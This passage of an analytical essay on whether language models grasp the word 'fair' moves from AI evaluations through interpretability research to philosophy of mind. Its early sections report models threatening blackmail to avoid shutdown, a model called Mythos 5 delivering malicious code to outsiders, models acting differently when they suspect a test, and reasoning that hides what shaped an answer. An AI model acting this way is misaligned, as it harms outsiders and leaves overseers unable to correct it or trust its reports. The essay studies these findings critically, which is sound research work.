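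The o3 results come from intermediate versions without safety training, and mostly from coding, so they don't establish that released models keep promises only for approval. But they show how to investigate the explanation that the Mythos 5 replays left open. Researchers could give one copy of the model a set of documents in which the grader rewards staying within the limits of an exercise but the developers want only success. They could give another copy documents in which the grader rewards only success but the developers want the model to stay within the limits.

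### When a model knows it is a test

Højmark and colleagues used documents partly because models can see through a preference stated in the prompt. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A tester who read only the model's choice would have recorded the opposite of its motive.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a language model's behaviour can misrepresent its values. The model may realise that someone is testing its values and behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse because it thinks that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. Similarly, a boy may share a cake only because he knows that his grandmother is watching from behind the door. If he thinks the cake is plastic, he may put all of it on his own plate and mean nothing by it.

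Both affect the results of their 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. However, its instructions had ruled out such attacks even within the exercise. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised a test of its values 45% of the time, but it had considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. So it probably wasn't behaving well for show, and its high rate of attacks is hard to dismiss.

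The low rates for Anthropic's later models are harder to interpret because these models suspected a test of their values much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. When a model suspects such a test, good conduct is only weak evidence in its favour, although bad conduct is still strong evidence against it.

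Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident is a reason to do so, because Mythos 5 treated its targets as simulated when they were real.

### Teaching reasons or examples

In a 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model would learn that an employee planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the model's other options, and many models threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes criticism of this kind of test, including an AISI report that found many of them anecdotal and lacking control conditions, and compared them to the 1970s studies of signing chimpanzees. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often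 models would blackmail anyone in real use, but researchers can still use it to compare different kinds of training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used it this way, along with tests that tempted a model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on new examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained its decision reduced the rate to about 3%.

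Both sets of examples closely resembled the tests. To see whether the lesson would carry over to unfamiliar cases, Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on these worked as well as training on a set of temptations 28 times the size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included the imitation temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5. It seems to have learned to avoid a particular kind of misconduct without fully learning the principle behind it.

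This is encouraging evidence for teaching reasons, but the comparison didn't isolate their effect. To get the better examples, the researchers had instructed the assistant to be transparent, oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, so the decisions may have improved as well as the explanations. The same problem affects the advice conversations. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, but that step could have changed anything about the answers. A stricter experiment would keep every decision the same and add good reasons to one set of examples and equally long but irrelevant remarks to the other. It would also need to check whether practice with dilemmas had made the model better at recognising a test.

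Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles, and worried that the models might learn to recite the principles without adopting them. Models that recalled the principles better also tended to behave better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they weren't just reciting. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Hare's "inverted commas" speaker, who reports other people's values instead of his own, would also answer differently.

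The researchers warn that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Anthropic has used them on every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, a month after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so when it attacked a stranger in July, it had presumably already learned many reasons not to harm strangers.

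## Can looking inside a model settle what its answers cannot?

Researchers with full access to a language model can record every number it calculates as it decides that a division of cake is unfair, whereas nobody can record every signal in a six-year-old's brain as she makes the same judgment. They can also change some of those numbers and run the model again. Even if two models give identical answers, researchers might find from these records that one relied on who ate cake yesterday and the other on how the tester phrased the question.

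### Probes and interventions

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that Ana had no cake yesterday. She gives it a thousand stories, half of which include this fact, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of story apart from these numbers alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

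score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where the *x*'s are the activations and training sets the *w*'s and *b*. A positive score means "Ana had none". If the probe is usually right about new stories, the activations contain the information.

Even if a probe finds information inside a model, the model may not use it. A dentist can estimate a child's age from her teeth, but the child doesn't use her teeth to tell someone how old she is. A complicated probe might also compute the answer itself from cruder information, so careful researchers try the same probe on an untrained model for comparison.

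To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change its activations. She keeps the story the same but makes the activations match a story in which Ana had two slices. If the verdict on giving Ana the bigger slice switches from "fair" to "unfair", the model was relying on its record of yesterday. She should also make equally large random changes for comparison, because a big enough disturbance could alter any answer.

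### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which studied a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns to place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", from 20 million games of random legal play, with no description of the rules or the board.

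After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Memory can't explain this, because when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, the error rate on games the model had never seen was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but slightly more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained model, the more complex probes were wrong about 26% of the time.

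Next, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the model can't have been recalling a familiar position. This is good evidence that the model used a record of the board to choose its moves.

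Later work made this record look simpler. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The first linear probes had failed because they used colour, while the model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that they learned similar features of the board.

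Other work found that the record explains only part of what the model does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) reports that the model also uses various brittle shortcuts. Performance also depends on the training games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a test that forces moves a model would not have chosen. The model trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately, even though a probe could read about 90% of the squares correctly from it.

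Chess provides a clearer case of a model containing information that it apparently doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves. One model, trained on 10 million random games, almost always made legal moves in ordinary play. But when an opponent steered towards positions where an illegal reply was likely, the model made an illegal move in 97% of games.

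A second opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the model had relied on the board that the probe was reading, these moves should often have led it to play illegally, but it made an illegal move in only 54% of games, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random. When the model did make an illegal move, that move was legal on the board the probe read only 14% of the time. In the other cases, the model made the move even though it had the information needed to reject it.

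Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes decode play no causal role in most of the models. But they probed only the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing its move. The model might have used a record of the board in earlier layers, as the Othello model did, and the probe might have found a leftover copy.

### Is there a moral part of the model?

Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may find "justified" a more likely continuation than "wrong". Researchers can find components that affect this preference, but that doesn't show that these components are the model's moral machinery. A component could be responding to the moral subject matter, the need to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

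In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separated the three possibilities in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 282 pairs of short phrases, each pair with a better and a worse version. Some pairs differed morally, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the use of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. A third group did not concern anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Each phrase appeared in two forms, one ending in "is morally" and the other in just "is".

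Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated 242 of the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with the intended category. The raters scored how much the difference within each pair was a moral one, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

The study concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones. Liga and colleagues ran each model on the worse phrase but copied in the output of a single head from its run on the better one. The change in the model's preference for positive words such as "good" over negative ones such as "wrong" is that head's effect, *e*. They then calculated the head's share of the total:

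share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / (sum of |*e*| over all heads)

Using shares avoids the serious mistake of treating a difference found in nearly every head as strong evidence about a particular one. In one small model, a simple comparison found that 442 of the 512 heads had larger effects on moral phrases than on neutral ones.

In earlier tests, the researchers had picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral phrases. On the new pairs, these heads had about the same share of the effect for moral matters as for other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the word "morally" was present and 0.90 when it was absent. With the word present, removing the ten heads reduced the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% in moral pairs and 28% in the others. Removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%. With the word absent, the heads mattered just as much for winning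 or losing a raffle as for other norms, so they seem to belong to a general system for telling good from bad.

The researchers also examined features, which are patterns of activation that a second network learns to pick out. Features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for real moral phrases, and nearly inactive when the word was missing. However, these features captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models may distinguish the two versions in ways these features don't capture.

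All 14 models could nevertheless identify the kind of norm at stake. Their completions of "is a matter of" agreed with the human raters 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the activity associated with moral words in eight models usually weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11%, so the verdict hardly depends on this information even though it is present.

The study does not show that these models have no grasp of morality. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or apply a general one, and a girl who judges stolen cake and bad manners by the same sense of good and bad may understand both. The study is stronger evidence against treating a "moral" component in a model as a sign of moral understanding.

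The pairs are also much easier than questions about fairness. "Mocking" sounds bad whoever is doing it, but whether "the bigger slice" is fair depends on what happened earlier. A harder version would use two stories that differ only in those earlier events and copy the model's activity from one to the other. It should also cover more than verbal verdicts, because when the models had to choose between two options, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of them.

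### Is fairness separate from care?

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for distinctions within morality. The study used the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people's moral judgments respond to: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In each of three open OLMo models, it trained a linear probe for each concern to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones.

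A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so the probes for two concerns can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The six directions would be nearly identical if a model represented only that a text was about morality, and at right angles if it represented the concerns as unrelated. In the smallest model, the average cosine was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic. The models therefore represent the moral concerns as distinct but related.

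The directions may have something other than morality in common. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't test for this. The directions also depend on the examples used to find them. When a fairness direction came from a different published set of stories, its cosine similarity with the original was only 0.14. That is well above chance, but it leaves some doubt about whether either direction is the model's general representation of fairness.

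Even a perfectly clear fairness direction would be weak evidence of mastery, because the probe separates sentences about fairness from neutral ones, not fair divisions from unfair ones. A boy who thinks "fair" means "equal" can also tell that a story is about fairness rather than loyalty. Telling the concerns apart is probably necessary for mastering them, but far from sufficient. The study also mainly examines what probes can read. It includes some interventions, but it doesn't compare them with random directions, and Reblitz-Richardson calls them preliminary.

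### Levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose a way to base claims about understanding on such findings. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels by the kind of connection grasped. The last column of the table applies these levels to the cake.

| Level | What researchers would find inside the model | Counterpart for "fair" |
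|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that responds to one thing under many descriptions and affects the output | A feature for unfair treatment in any wording or language |
| State of the world | Links between features that represent facts, updated as things change | A running record of who has had how much cake |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces memorised cases | A procedure that works out the verdict from that record |

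Their main example of the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, most strongly when they involved the bridge itself. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated claims that it was the bridge. Their example of the second level is the Othello model.

For the third, they use a small model that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 113 more than 13. At first it memorised the sums it had seen and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. Researchers found that it was turning numbers into angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score that was roughly the sum, over five values of *k*, of

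cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

When *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. When *c* is wrong, the cosine is lower for at least some values of *k*. The researchers disabled either this procedure or everything else at different points in training, which let them track the model's change from memorizing answers to calculating them.

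This is close to what a tester would want to know about "fair", which is whether a speaker is recalling cases or working out the answer. It also gives partial mastery a definite meaning, since for a while the model had both memorised sums and an incomplete procedure for working them out.

But Beckmann and Queloz apply the levels to individual mechanisms, so the proposal doesn't provide a scale for whole models. They stress that a model usually runs many mechanisms at once, from memorised text to general procedures. In experiments on logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's form, but others that responded to how plausible the statements sounded could override it. Such a model contains a mechanism at the highest level of understanding and still gives the wrong answer. A graded measure would have to include how much each mechanism contributes to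 the answers, and in which cases. Shares like those in the study of moral phrases might be a start, though the effects of separate components don't simply add up.

Value words raise a further difficulty because they may have no short rule. Addition has one, so a compact procedure is a good sign that a model has mastered it. But if McDowell is right that fair cases share no neutral pattern, even a perfect judge of fairness may not have a compact procedure for it. The boy who thinks "fair" means "equal" does have one, so a researcher who rewarded simplicity would rank him above his grandmother.

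### Does a model's written reasoning report what produced its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make probes unnecessary. If the reasoning mentions that Tom had no cake yesterday, a tester might assume that the verdict depended on that fact.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the assumption is unsafe. They pushed two models towards particular answers, for instance by having the user suggest one or by making "(A)" the correct answer in every earlier example. The models often gave the wrong answer they were pushed towards and wrote plausible explanations supporting it. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the influence.

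Models trained to reason at length are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more or less often.

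A model can also misdescribe a method that works. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59: one mechanism estimates the size of the total while others work out its final digits. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but said they chose it for its quality. Someone can therefore understand a matter and still give a false account of how they reached their verdict, though that account can't be evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

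Written reasoning can still influence an answer, and researchers can test this by changing the text. In another 2023 study, Anthropic's researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks this usually changed the final answer, but on others it rarely did, which suggests that in those cases the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. A tester could replace "Tom had none yesterday" with "Tom had two slices yesterday" in the model's reasoning and see whether the verdict changes to match.

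A model's omissions are hard to interpret for the same reason. In many of the attacks in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model wrote no reasoning about harm to real people. That doesn't show that it failed to register the harm. Researchers could have used a probe to look for a representation of the harm in the model's activations, and strengthened that representation to test whether this would have stopped the attack.

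### What would mastery of "fair" look like inside?

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The chess models have 86 million parameters, and the two studies of moral representations used models with at most 14 billion. Larger models may organise moral judgment differently. Researchers outside the leading companies can't examine the activations of the strongest models, whose answers are the hardest to tell from a competent speaker's.

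A probe also detects only what someone trains it to detect. The first linear probes nearly missed the Othello board because they were trained to detect "black" and "white". A model may likewise represent fairness in an unexpected way, perhaps as something owed to a particular person rather than as a property of the division. Failing to find a concept with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

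Even with access to larger models, researchers would still need to know what mastery consists of. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out what is needed to say that the Othello model understands the game. It specifies what the model has to understand, which is how each move changes the board and which moves are legal. It also specifies the rules that connect the model's tokens with squares on a real board. Because everyone agrees on these rules, researchers could check the model's record of the board against the true position.

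For "fair", a researcher can specify some of the relevant facts, such as who had cake yesterday and who did the baking, and test whether they affect the model's verdict in the right direction. But competent people disagree about how much the baking should count. A researcher who thought fair shares were always equal might look for a procedure that divides the cake by the number of children, find it, and report that the model had mastered the word.

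## Would a perfect imitation still be an imitation?

Suppose a speaker passes every test anyone sets of whether it understands the word "fair". It judges new divisions of cake as a thoughtful person would, hesitates over the hard ones, gives good reasons, and keeps to its judgments when the tester changes the wording. No existing language model is this good. But if such a speaker could still have no grasp of fairness, then nothing a speaker says could prove mastery. Some philosophers have tried to describe a speaker that passes every test without grasping the concept, while others think that passing them all would mean it had mastered the concept.

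### A man who answers in Chinese

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle discussed a program that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers held that a computer running such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI".

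Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument in three steps, which in simpler words are:

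1. If strong AI is true, there could be a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

If someone passed an account of a quarrel over a cake into the room, the man might hand back a wise verdict without knowing that it was about cake. Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he puts his understanding of Chinese in the room at zero, so appealing to degrees doesn't answer his argument.

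The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block have both argued that this would be more like having two people in one head. Suppose the man believes that fair shares are always equal, but the answers he gives in Chinese consistently defend a bigger slice for the baker. Those answers express a reasoned view that isn't his. When he says in English that he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, he can report only on his own understanding.

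Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second understander is the quality of the answers, and that whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply doesn't establish that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his own argument depends on the claim that nothing in the room does, and the man's not understanding Chinese doesn't establish that either.

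Other critics argued that a program would surely understand Chinese if it simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes that matches the brain's connections, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argues that a simulation copies the brain's pattern of activity but not its causal power to produce understanding. He leaves it to science to find out which other materials might have this power. No test of conversation could help, because the simulation is assumed to give the same answers as the brain.

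### A table of every possible reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine with a much simpler method. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible, and stores the list in the machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and continues in the same way.

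The machine would answer every question about fairness sensibly, including ones no judge had ever asked. But Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it. Block would still count Martians who think very differently from humans as intelligent. He rules out only certain methods, such as looking up every answer.

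An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block quotes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations.

The table would have to be impossibly large for even a short conversation. Suppose the machine stores one reply to each possible sequence of remarks by the judge, who has 10^15 possible remarks each time. It needs 10^15 replies for the first remark, 10^30 for the first two, and 10^90 for the first six. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion replies. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks each time, the table would need more replies than there are atoms by the 27th remark.

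A language model with a trillion (10^12) parameters has only one parameter for every thousand replies the table would need for the first remark alone. It can't be working from such a table, so it must use methods that cover many cases at once, though those methods might still be poor. Block suggests that a small table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

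Block answers the objection about his machine's size by saying it only has to be logically possible. This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. But it gives no reason to suspect that a real speaker who keeps answering new questions well is using a lookup table.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

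Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is about what a speaker can learn from text. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies, though it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus may manage small talk but will fail when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, or asks how to fend off an attacking bear with only some sticks.

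They reason that meaning connects the form of language, such as marks or sounds, with something outside language, including what speakers intend to communicate. A system trained only on form gets just one side of this connection, so it can't learn meaning. They add that a sensitive enough test would reveal that it hasn't. The octopus therefore differs from the man in the Chinese room, whose answers never reveal that he doesn't understand Chinese.

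Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, an early language model, prompts about the bear and some simple arithmetic. It did badly, and they argued that such arithmetic was beyond any model trained purely on text. This looked wrong within weeks. Julian Michael reports in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 is a clean test of the prediction because it was trained only to predict text, whereas many later models have had other training and can process images. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also points to small models that other researchers had taught to add.

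Bender replied that the examples were meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, and that whether it could fool A was not really the point. Michael largely accepts this and notes that someone who needs such careful prompting would not be much help in a bear attack. But he thinks the original failures were weak evidence. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, which is a different task from giving correct answers. People write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", and a model that reproduces this habit may still have the information that pigs walk.

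The strongest reply to the octopus argument is that text carries a lot of information about the world, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could only watch lights in the sky. The octopus could consider many theories of what the messages are about and prefer the simplest one that explains them.

In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a system has plenty of text and plenty of photographs, but nothing to show which go together, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Models trained on images and models trained on text both tend to represent cats as closer to dogs than to aeroplanes. Using only such similarities, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, matched many sets of image categories to the right words without any labelled examples. The results depended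 heavily on which categories they chose, and matching "dog" to pictures of dogs is much easier than counting the ones that jump. Still, text and pictures evidently share more structure than the thought experiment would lead one to expect.

If the octopus never failed, Bender and Koller's prediction would be false, and they would have to argue instead that its words aren't connected to the world in the right way. This argument is disputable, because Burge's patient has thoughts about arthritis partly through other people's use of the word, and the octopus likewise learned "coconut" from people who had seen coconuts. The argument is also weaker for "fair" than for "coconut", because people mostly teach each other about fairness by arguing.

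### What more could anyone ask for?

Alan Turing answered a similar doubt in the 1950 paper that introduced his test. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we assume they think without such proof. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. If the machine could sustain such a conversation, Turing expected most people to drop the objection.

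Searle answers that the issue is what understanding is, not how we know that other people have it. We also have evidence beyond conversation that other people understand, since their brains are like ours. Turing's reply works best against someone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. Someone who only wants more evidence about an unfamiliar kind of speaker isn't being inconsistent.

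In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Turing. An engineer could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out its best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really has beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. The best way to predict the perfect imitator's verdict on a cake would be to work out what was fair, and for Dennett that would leave no further question of whether it really had the concept.

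Block's machine looks like a counterexample, because the same strategy would predict its answers. Dennett had argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that a table of that size can't exist, so a demanding enough conversation is still a good test of any real machine. He and Block therefore disagree less about actual speakers than about what the words "thought" and "intelligence" mean.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. If so, a speaker who can use "fair" perfectly has nothing left to learn about its meaning. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, similarly thought that a robot that behaved like a human speaker would have as good a claim to know a language, whatever its inner workings. But people's use of "fair" extends beyond conversation to acts such as recutting a cake, handing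 back money and apologising. A chatbot that only produces text has at most part of this use, so these accounts support a perfect imitator's claim to know the word's meaning only if it can also take part in the rest.

### Being held to what one says

Robert Brandom argues that a speaker, unlike a parrot, knows what follows from their words. His *Making It Explicit* (1994) adds that a speaker takes on a commitment by asserting something. They accept its consequences, allow others to rely on it, and owe them a reason if challenged. Speakers keep track of what everyone, including themselves, is committed to and entitled to say, like players keeping score.

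Suppose a girl says her slice is unfairly small, since her brother had cake yesterday. A week later, she is the one who had cake the day before, but she still wants the bigger slice. Her brother can remind her that she counted the previous day's cake last time. She then has to accept a smaller slice, withdraw what she said last week or point to a difference between the cases. A parrot that squawks "fair" and then "unfair" hasn't contradicted itself, so nobody can challenge it in this way.

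Language models meet the part of this standard that concerns inference fairly well, though unevenly. They can usually draw consequences from a claim, and when a user points out a contradiction, they can withdraw one of the claims or defend both. Holding them to a claim is harder, because a model that calls a division unfair in one conversation may call it fair in another, with no record of what it said before. It isn't clear who has then broken a commitment. If each conversation counts as a separate speaker, that speaker stops existing when the conversation ends. If the developer is responsible, it may still not hold the views the model expressed, just as a parent can be responsible for damage a child causes without sharing the child's opinions.

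Better memory would remove some of these difficulties. In Brandom's account, people have commitments because they treat one another as having them. If a machine remembered its claims, defended or withdrew them when challenged, and held people to theirs, it would be hard to say what else his standard requires.

### Plus and quus

Brandom's standard assumes that there is a fact about which rule a speaker is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, which he found in Wittgenstein, that there may be no such fact. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

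*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. The suggestion is absurd, but the sceptic wants to know which fact about her makes it false. Kripke considered several candidates:

- Her past answers fit both rules.
- She may have told herself to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask the same question about what she meant by "count".
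- She may be disposed to say 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime. What she would say isn't the same as what she ought to say.
- She may have a special feeling when she adds, but no feeling contains the answers to sums she has never thought about.
- Addition is simpler. But simplicity helps us choose between theories about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact to have theories about.

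The last point also limits Guerzhoy's defence of the octopus. A preference for simple theories might explain how the octopus arrives at a rule that works, but not what makes this the rule it is following.

The same doubt arises about "fair". Let "quair" mean fair when fewer than 57 people are sharing, and otherwise that the tallest person gets everything. If a child has only talked about sharing among fewer than 57 people, everything she has said about fairness fits "quair" too. Asking her about a party of 60 would rule out "quair" but not every other odd rule, as with the alphabetical reading of "fair".

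Critics of language models sometimes argue that a finite body of text can't fix what words mean. If Kripke's argument works, the same problem applies to people, who also learn from finitely many examples and give finitely many answers. Examining the inside of a network or a brain doesn't solve it. Researchers may discover exactly how a network adds, and so predict its outputs, but Kripke pointed out that machines can break down. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the machine is supposed to do, which its wiring alone doesn't determine. A scan of the woman's brain would leave the same question open.

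### Who corrects whom?

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that nothing about the woman considered alone settles what she means, and looks to the people around her. If a child says that 68 + 57 is 5, other people correct her. Once her answers agree with theirs often enough, they say that she has grasped addition and trust her with the shopping. On this view, when they say that she means "plus", they are accepting her into a practice in which others can tell her that she is wrong, not describing a hidden fact about her.

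Many philosophers reject this solution, and some reject the problem. In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn argued that a community faces the same problem as an individual, because its past use is also finite and fits endlessly many rules. Others, following David Lewis, say that addition is a more natural operation than quus, and that words tend to mean the more natural thing. This helps less with "fair" if McDowell is right that fair acts share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms.

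A community also does less to settle the use of "fair" than the use of "plus". People who can add nearly always agree, so someone who keeps getting different answers is almost certainly wrong. But someone who disagrees with nearly everyone about what is fair may be right, as the first abolitionists were.

The community can contribute a way of arguing. Someone who thinks the baker should get the biggest slice has to give reasons that other people recognise as relevant to fairness, such as work, need or a promise, and she and they can correct each other. By this standard, a speaker who accepts every correction is as much an outsider as one who accepts none. A model that changes its verdict whenever a user objects may match the community's opinion perfectly when the user shares it, but it isn't using reasons to correct other people, as the abolitionists did.

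### Grasp and conscious experience

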